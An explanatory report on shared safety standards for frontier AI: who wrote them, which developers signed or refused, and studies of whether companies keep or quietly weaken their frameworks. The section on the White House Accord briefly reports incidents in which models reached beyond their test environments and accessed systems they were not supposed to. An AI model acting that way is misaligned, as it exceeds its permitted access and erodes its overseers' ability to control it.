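# Why AI Developers and Regulators Accept or Resist Shared Safety Standards

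## What a shared safety standard is and what counts as accepting one

A shared safety standard sets out what safe development requires and is meant to bind or guide more than one developer. Companies, standards bodies and governments have written these standards for the most capable AI systems, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The standards usually call on developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders check the tests, protect the model from theft, and report serious accidents. Disagreements are mostly about who should write the rules, how binding they should be, and whether a company should follow them when its rivals do not.

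*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed much of the present agenda. It used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. It argued that these models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and capabilities tend to spread. As a minimum, it proposed risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, a fixed procedure for deciding how to release a model based on its assessed risk, and monitoring after release. People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, which called industry self-regulation an important first step that would probably not be enough without government involvement.

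The International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology (IEC) define "standard" more narrowly, as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus for common and repeated use. This definition excludes pledges that companies sign at a summit. In arguments about frontier AI, people generally use the word in its wider sense.

### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, issues the grades twice a year. Each developer knows far more about its own unreleased models than anyone else does, and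 most of the difficulties described below follow from that.

Legislators pass the laws and regulators apply them. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. In China, the Cyberspace Administration is one of several agencies that can punish violations. In the United States, state legislatures such as California's have written rules specifically for frontier developers.

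Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and publish guidance but generally cannot block a release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that more countries have set up such institutes.

Formal standards bodies include ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, and the European organisations CEN and CENELEC. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who work on AI standards or use them. The interviewees said the international bodies have strong reputations and sound procedures, but that few companies adopt their AI standards. One reason they gave was that industry groups and government institutes already publish guidance that serves much the same purpose. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI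 Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies plan to found a standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight. It would resemble a self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members.

External evaluators are people or bodies outside a company who test its models or check its safety practices. Some are private groups, such as METR, which studies how much models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Others are government institutes. The public uses the products, bears some of the risk and elects the legislators, though it does not sign agreements or test models.

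### Four kinds of instrument

A **frontier safety framework** is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it says it will apply. The company writes it, interprets it and can rewrite it. If the company breaks it, critics may complain and staff may resign, but nobody can impose a penalty unless some law provides for one. A framework covers only one company, so it is not itself a shared standard, but companies carry out shared standards largely through their frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that 16 developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

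A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. Often several companies sign the same text, with a government as host. In November 2026 the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed one, promising to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. A company that breaks its promise damages its reputation only if someone notices.

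A **code of practice or technical standard tied to a law** can be voluntary even though the duties it helps companies meet are binding. The EU's AI Act places general duties on the providers of the most capable models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details one way to meet them. The independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. A company that declines to sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. Even for a company that signs, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards with a stronger effect, and Roberts and Ziosi explain that a company that follows them will be presumed to conform to the Act.

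China has a similar arrangement. Its recommended technical standards carry no penalties of their own, but regulators consult them when they judge compliance with binding rules. A company that ignores the standards can therefore be found in breach of those rules.

A **statute** is a law passed by a legislature, and the state can punish those who break it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Chinese national law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, suspension of the service and, in some cases, prison.

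On outside testing, the voluntary EU code requires more than the binding rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and of the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. On that wording, a developer that involved no evaluators could comply by saying so. Signatories of the EU code must arrange an outside test, with two exceptions.

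### What a frontier safety framework contains

Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve developers, using the versions available before their report appeared in February 2026. The frameworks share a basic design. Each names the risks it covers, most often chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover risks such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

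The core is a set of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, for instance, then the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. The "if" is a capability threshold, and developers usually arrange thresholds in tiers:

- OpenAI had two. A model rated "High" needed safeguards and security controls; at "Critical" the company would halt further development until those controls met a specified standard.
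- Meta would release a "Moderate" model with mitigations, withhold a "High" one and stop development at "Critical".
- NVIDIA scored models from one to five, and the score determined who had to approve the risk assessment, up to an independent committee at the top.
- xAI set its thresholds by scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities.

Developers sometimes apply stronger safeguards without proof that a model has crossed the threshold requiring them. Several did so in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed one.

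A framework also describes which tests the developer runs to check whether a model has reached a threshold, how often it runs them, and how large a margin it leaves between a worrying result and the threshold. The twelve frameworks differed considerably on these points. They also differed on the most drastic remedy, with some developers committing only to pause development and others to delete the model.

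A precise threshold is less useful if the people under most pressure to release a model can also set the threshold aside. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Signatories of the EU code must include more in their document. They must state and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier reached so far. They must also say whether governments or other outsiders have input into the decision to proceed, assign responsibility inside the company, and explain how they will update the document. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the document's confirmation.

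AI safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues also found no standardised external audits, another familiar practice in older industries, of whether developers follow their frameworks.

### Acceptance as a scale

For a company, accepting a standard can mean praising it, signing it, implementing it, or keeping to it when doing so puts the company at a disadvantage. Each of these steps requires more than the one before, and each has a corresponding form of resistance.

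Some companies praise shared safety standards, while others openly reject them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A milder option is to sign only one chapter of a code, or to sign with reservations.

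Weak implementation is harder to spot because the paperwork exists. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a breach to the decision whether to deploy.

Later revision means that developers change a commitment when it starts to constrain them. The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. Some had added a competitor clause, which makes the pledge depend on what rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

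Developers can also revise their frameworks without resisting a shared standard. Signatories of the EU code have to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless. A revision is suspicious when it lowers a requirement just as the developer's models come near it.

A developer can also take some of these steps without the others. Meta refuses coordination but publishes its own framework. Chinese developers make few voluntary commitments, but that may partly reflect a system in which companies instead align themselves early with draft rules and official guidance. The Future of Life Institute says it is not obvious whether companies keep more reliably to their own promises or to rules not yet in force. Governments also accept standards to different degrees. A minister can welcome a standard, sign a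 declaration, get it into law, and then enforce it against a company the country is proud of.

### One rule, step by step

Take a rule that a qualified outside body must test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release.

| Step | What the developer does | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Its chief executive backs outside testing in a speech or a hearing | The statement |
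| Signature | It signs a text containing the rule | The text, the list of signatories, any reservations |
| Implementation | It engages a qualified evaluator and provides access and enough time before release | The evaluator's name, the dates and the level of access, if someone publishes them |
| Compliance when costly | The evaluator finds a danger or needs more time, a rival is about to launch, and the developer holds the model back | A delay, often without the reason for it |

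Outsiders can see less of what developers do as the steps get more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what eight developers had disclosed about outside tests of 2025 models. It lists Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned", which means the institute found no disclosure, though tests may still have been run. Google DeepMind reported outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro without naming the testers, and its own experts reviewed the results and wrote the reports.

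OpenAI disclosed more about the outside testing of GPT-5 than most developers disclose about theirs. It named nine private and government testers and said the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. Under the EU code, 20 business days, or four weeks, is an appropriate period for most risks. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish their pre-release findings. The outside tests finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, and a rule about public release does not cover internal deployment. Much of this information comes from the companies' answers to a survey, so even the better-documented cases depend on their candour.

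The EU code lets a signatory skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. Someone who sees a model released without an outside test therefore cannot tell whether the signatory broke the code or was exempt. The AI Office is better placed to judge because it receives the signatories' reports.

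### Why a signature does not explain itself

Three factors may lead developers and regulators to accept or resist a standard. Competitive pressure is a developer's fear that a safeguard will take time or money that its rivals do not spend. Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to make a rule, so even people who dislike the rule should follow it. Group identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a profession, party or nation, and it can make their judgement of a rule depend partly on who proposed it.

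A developer's signature on the rule on outside testing doesn't show why it signed. The developer may already pay for such tests and want its rivals to bear the same expense. Its executives may think the drafters were entitled to set the rule, or may trust the text because they trained and worked with the people who proposed it. If a law backs the rule, the company's lawyers may have judged that signing was the cheapest way to show compliance. More than one of these motives may be present. Refusals are just as ambiguous, since a company that publicly objects to a rule's author may be worried mainly about the rule's cost.

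Motives are also hard to attribute when a company signs a standard. Beliefs about legitimacy and loyalties to a group belong to individuals, but the decision to sign is negotiated among executives, lawyers, investors and researchers, who may have wanted it for different reasons.

Separating the drivers requires observing how people behave when conditions change. If the developer drops the test as soon as a rival does, competition probably mattered more than any belief in the drafters' authority. If people reject a rule from one author but accept the same words from another, cost cannot be the reason, because the cost is identical. This second comparison does not separate legitimacy from group identity, since changing the author changes both who had the right to write the rule and which group it seems to favour. Separating those two requires keeping the author the same and changing only the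 procedure, for example whether the people affected got a hearing.

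## Which developers have signed common standards and which have refused

Since 2023, governments have sponsored five prominent texts on AI safety for developers to sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all five. Google, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere have each signed four. Meta has signed three, but not the two from Brussels and Paris. Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed none.

FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* names the 16 companies that signed the commitments the Biden White House first published in July 2023. The British government published the signatories for the 2024 Seoul summit. The European Commission published its list of signatories to the EU Code in August 2025. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, described it as the full list so far. Infosecurity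 Magazine names the six executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the names that Canada's Prime Minister's Office announced for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| Developer | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code of Practice (list of August 2025) | White House Accord (September 2026) | Paris Call (list of November 2026) |
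|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | No (attended) | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | No (attended) | No |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | No |
| xAI | No | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | No |
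| Nvidia | Signed | Joined later | No | Signed | No |
| Cohere | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Z.ai | No | Signed, as Zhipu AI | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

A "No" means only that the company is missing from the list. It may have refused, or the host may never have asked it. Some companies barely existed when the first text appeared. xAI, for example, announced itself in July 2023, the month the first group signed at the White House. The EU Code and the Paris Call remain open to new signatories.

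Ten companies signed the Paris Call, although some accounts of the day mention seven, probably a count of the companies at the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that executives from seven companies took part, in person or by video. The five signatories missing from the table are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

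The table's rows for Chinese companies understate their involvement in common standards. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese national standard on the security of generative AI services, which covers training data, model safety and safety assessment but does not mention frontier risks. Alibaba helped draft a binding national standard on labelling AI-generated content. Neither company has joined the five international texts on the most capable models, four of which came from the White House, Brussels or Paris.

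### What each text asks and what a breach costs

The 2023 White House commitments included internal and external security testing, progress towards sharing information, and work on technology for detecting AI-generated content. FedScoop notes that they contained no explicit rules and mostly concerned the future. It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to make progress towards something, and a breach carried no penalty. The commitments also depended on the administration that had collected them. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would. Inflection AI said its commitments remained in place. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

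The Seoul commitments went further in one respect. In *AI safety institutes form network*, Hemmadi (2024) reports that sixteen companies agreed to assess frontier models for potential harms, to set thresholds at which the risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate. The last promise is, on paper, the most drastic in the record, since it could oblige a company to abandon a product. But each company sets its own threshold, so one that defines "intolerable" narrowly enough will never have to stop, and no authority can punish a company that ignores its threshold. The companies also promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which at least gives outsiders a document to hold them to.

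The EU Code is much more specific. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which contains the deadlines and procedures described earlier, applies only to providers of the most capable models. The Code is also the only one of the five texts backed by a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act rather than the Code, but a signatory that neglects the Code loses its easiest way of showing that it obeys the Act.

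The White House Accord fits on a single page, with a second page for signatures. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
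2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent events. Infosecurity Magazine points out that three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

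The Accord leaves most of the detail to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The signatories promise instead to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* adds that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had previously promised to, so signing required little new from them on those steps. The Accord creates no new legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

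It became somewhat more concrete on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. CNA reported them from a White House statement:

| Date | Milestone | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls into effect | The companies "agreed" |
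| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do so |

These dates matter because outsiders can check whether companies meet at least some of them, such as the end-of-December deadline for hiring an auditor. The quality of the arrangement is harder to judge because the companies' minimum standards are internal and the reported milestones include no requirements for their content. The wording is also weakest for the board committee, the layer with the most authority over a company's executives.

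The Paris Call is broader than the Accord. The developers that signed it promise to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. They also promise to work with governments and researchers on a common framework for evaluating risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. ABC Color reports that the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

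Much of this is a plan for a standard that does not exist yet. A shared repository would let outsiders compare developers directly, which no other text here offers, but people would first have to agree on its format. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* notes that the Call has no sanctions or compulsory deadlines and names no international authority able to order a model's suspension. The developers would supervise any pause themselves. The same article says researchers and companies still disagree about access. Researchers want deep access to test systems rigorously, while companies say too much openness would expose vulnerabilities or sensitive data. For now the developers keep operational control of the checks. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what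 can it do?* that he had nothing against the statement's contents, but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

All five texts include some form of outside testing, but they differ in how precisely they define it. The 2023 commitments promise external security testing without further detail. The Seoul commitments include external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, but ask companies to consider independent third-party evaluations only "as appropriate". The Code says when a signatory must arrange an outside test, when it may skip one, and how long the evaluators should normally have. The Accord's auditor examines whether a company's controls work, but a company could satisfy that wording without letting the auditor test a model directly. In the Paris Call, developers agree to let qualified experts evaluate their systems, but no minimum period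 or level of access has emerged. If one developer gave evaluators three days and another gave them three weeks, only the Code would give an outsider grounds to object to the shorter test.

### The reasons that refusers have given

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, explained on LinkedIn why the company was refusing to sign the EU Code. He wrote that Europe was on the wrong path with AI, and that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures going far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would hold back development and release of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

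Meta's objection to the Code combines two complaints. One is about the cost to Meta and its customers. The other is about authority, since the drafters exceeded their task if they added requirements that the legislature had not enacted. The Code is voluntary, but that only partly answers the second complaint. Meta can show compliance with the Act in another way, but it has to guess what the AI Office will accept, and officials will probably judge any alternative against the Code.

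Meta had also objected to the Act itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta lobbied EU institutions between 2022 and 2023 to limit the Act's safety rules, opposed strict obligations for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source systems. Meta's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act would be more persuasive if the company had accepted the Act. But lobbying against the Act does not by itself predict refusal to sign the Code. OpenAI lobbied in 2023 to weaken parts of the Act and Google DeepMind opposed classing general-purpose models as high-risk, yet both later signed.

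xAI signed the safety and security chapter and left out the other two. In its announcement of July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would do serious harm to innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. The Code's structure allowed the company to separate these questions.

There is less public evidence about the Paris Call. BetaKit reported that Google and Meta had not signed, and neither company appears to have publicly explained why. Lack of contact is unlikely to explain Meta's absence. The Paris meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI executives had begun at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, attended the AI meeting at that summit, as did the heads of Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. All six of those companies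 signed in November. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said after the June meeting that he thought "the consensus was we need something". Meta therefore knew about the process early and had a chance to influence it. It may have disliked the result or something about the sponsors, but either explanation is a guess.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, which is puzzling because both had signed the three earlier texts, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* places Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, at the White House meeting, along with executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir. None of them signed. Their attendance does not prove that anyone offered them the Accord to sign, so they may not have refused it.

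### Positions that have changed

Mistral's behaviour has changed most clearly. In 2024 the European Commission invited companies to join the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for applying the principles of the AI Act before the law required it. IR-IA's *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact* reported that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft joined while Meta, Apple and Mistral stayed out. Mistral then signed the far more detailed Code in 2025 and the Paris Call in 2026. It may have changed course because binding duties were approaching. A European company could not expect to avoid the Act, so a recognised way of complying with it became more useful.

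Meta signed the Accord in Washington. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. He called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. This is hard to reconcile with his rejection of industry-wide coordination on safety, because the Accord's signatories agree to meet regularly and establish standards together. The two positions are compatible if he objects to outsiders or rivals deciding what Meta must do, but accepts an agreement under which each company runs its own controls and hires its own auditor. Signing the Accord does not resolve Meta's dispute over the EU Code, because the Accord is not a recognised way of complying with European law.

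### Do developers sign more readily when obligations are vague?

If companies will sign any standard too vague to constrain them, the Accord should have attracted developers that the Code deterred.

American developers were somewhat more willing to sign the vague Accord than the detailed Code. All five that the Future of Life Institute grades signed the Accord, while three signed the whole Code, xAI signed part of it and Meta refused. The difference is smaller among the eight American developers in the table of signatories, of which six signed the Accord and five signed the whole Code. Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted more of the Accord than of the Code, while Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse. This is weak evidence that vagueness made the difference, because the result depends heavily on whether Microsoft and Amazon are counted and the two texts differ in many ways besides their precision.

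The Code and the Accord had different potential signatories. Any provider of general-purpose models can sign the Code, while the Accord came out of one White House meeting, and it isn't clear which guests had the chance to sign. If Zuckerberg did draft the text, one of the six signatures is its author's and isn't evidence of how vagueness appeals to anyone else. The absence of Mistral and the Chinese developers is hardly evidence either, since nothing suggests the White House sought their signatures.

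The request also came from a different government. All six signatories of the Accord are American companies, and their own president wanted them to sign publicly, with his name on the same page. They also needed his support. The Associated Press describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres amid grassroots opposition from both parties, and Trump has backed that construction. He had also resisted calls for new safety rules and said that the firms should police themselves. An executive could reasonably have seen the Accord as a way to preserve that self-policing. No comparable bargain was available in Brussels, where the AI Act was already law.

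Because of that law, even a company that finds the Code burdensome may prefer to sign it, since a developer that refuses must prove compliance in some other way. Refusing the Accord creates no legal work. Precision can therefore make a text more attractive when there is a binding duty behind it, because the company's lawyers can see what will probably satisfy the regulator. In a pledge with no law behind it, the same detail would only add ways to fail. The Code is both the most precise of the five texts and the only one linked to fines, so we cannot tell from the record whether its precision or the fines led companies to sign or refuse it.

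The Code combines safety rules with copyright rules, which the Accord leaves out, so a company might reject the Code over a dispute unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The two texts are also more than a year apart, and in that time several of the Accord's signatories had to disclose that their models had accessed systems they were not supposed to. Those disclosures gave the companies a reason to sign a shared standard regardless of its wording.

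Comparing one company's choices across several texts removes some of these differences, and vagueness explains those choices poorly. Google signed the demanding Code but stayed out of the Paris Call, which has no sanctions or compulsory deadlines. Mistral skipped the AI Pact and signed the Code. Microsoft signed a loose text in Paris after leaving another unsigned in Washington. Meta's choices match the texts' sponsors more closely than their wording. It signed both White House texts and the Seoul commitments, and stayed out of the AI Pact, the Code and the Paris Call. Content may still have mattered to Meta in Paris, since the public repository of test results has no counterpart in the Accord. But vagueness cannot explain why Meta signed some loose texts and avoided others.

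xAI's partial signature comes closest to a fair test, because the sponsor, the date and the law were the same for every chapter. The company accepted the safety and security chapter, which is by far the longest and most detailed of the three, and rejected the shorter chapters on transparency and copyright. On that occasion at least, it seems to have cared about what the obligations were rather than how precisely the drafters had written them.

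## Whether companies do what they signed

A company can sign a document without changing what it does. Because there are no standardised outside audits, researchers have had to rely mostly on what companies publish for evidence of change. Only one of the main studies so far measures companies directly against a document they signed.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. The eight commitments are loosely worded, so the researchers made them checkable by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: whether the company does red-teaming internally, whether outsiders do it, and whether the tests cover every risk the text lists.

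A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, and the whole team settled those by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off.

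Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The average score for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed at zero in the text and 100 percent in the table of scores. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35 percent on red-teaming. Only half had published evidence of outside red-teaming, and Amazon and Microsoft were not among them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests covering all the listed risks.

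Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without audio or image models got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Each indicator counts equally, so companies get as much credit for joining a forum as for restricting access to model weights.

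Several companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Meta said that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers counted this as public reporting instead, because they took information sharing to mean something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic maintains a page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. The researchers recommended this format to other companies but did not endorse every claim on the page.

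The study has no measurements from before the companies signed, so even a perfect score would not show that signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies found it easy to sign.

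### What the safety frameworks promise

One promise in the Seoul commitments, to publish a frontier safety framework, is easy for outsiders to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies, had not published one. The twenty include companies that joined after the summit.

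*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies did publish. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that evaluates how AI companies manage risk, and they have revised the study since its release in December 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25 percent if it addresses the criterion partially, 50 percent if moderately, and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

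Anthropic scored 34 percent overall and OpenAI 33 percent. The United Arab Emirates company G42 came third with 24 percent; the study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting provisions that a competitor has already written.

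The frameworks did relatively well on procedures for deciding whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. They did much worse on outside scrutiny. No company scored above 25 percent for letting third parties vet its methods for testing capabilities, and all twelve scored zero on a commitment to let evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI therefore did not break a promise in its framework when it controlled what the outside testers of GPT-5 could publish.

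SaferAI's criteria are far more demanding than the Seoul commitments, so these percentages do not measure compliance with those commitments. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also scored only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well by setting a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Companies also may not do what their frameworks promise. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

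### Changes that companies did not announce

A framework's score goes out of date when the company rewrites the framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 framework versions from the same twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the newer one kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu put new commitments in a separate category. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change. A change was announced if the account identified it and its direction, partially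 announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed, and silent otherwise.

There are two ways to calculate the share of undisclosed changes:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64 percent) were undisclosed on the strict count and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient count. These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

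Google DeepMind's framework had set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, for instance to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, the company compared the pace only with "historical rates", while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

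Of 306 material changes companies made to existing commitments in their frameworks, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated them. If 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes, that share falls to slightly less than half. Meta's 2026 revision weakened, removed or relocated 11 commitments and added 57, while version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework weakened, removed or relocated 56 and added 26.

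The companies also disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict count, 70 percent of weakenings went undisclosed, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and the gap ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. This doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since, as Zhu points out, the people who write changelogs may simply be most enthusiastic about the new measures they have introduced.

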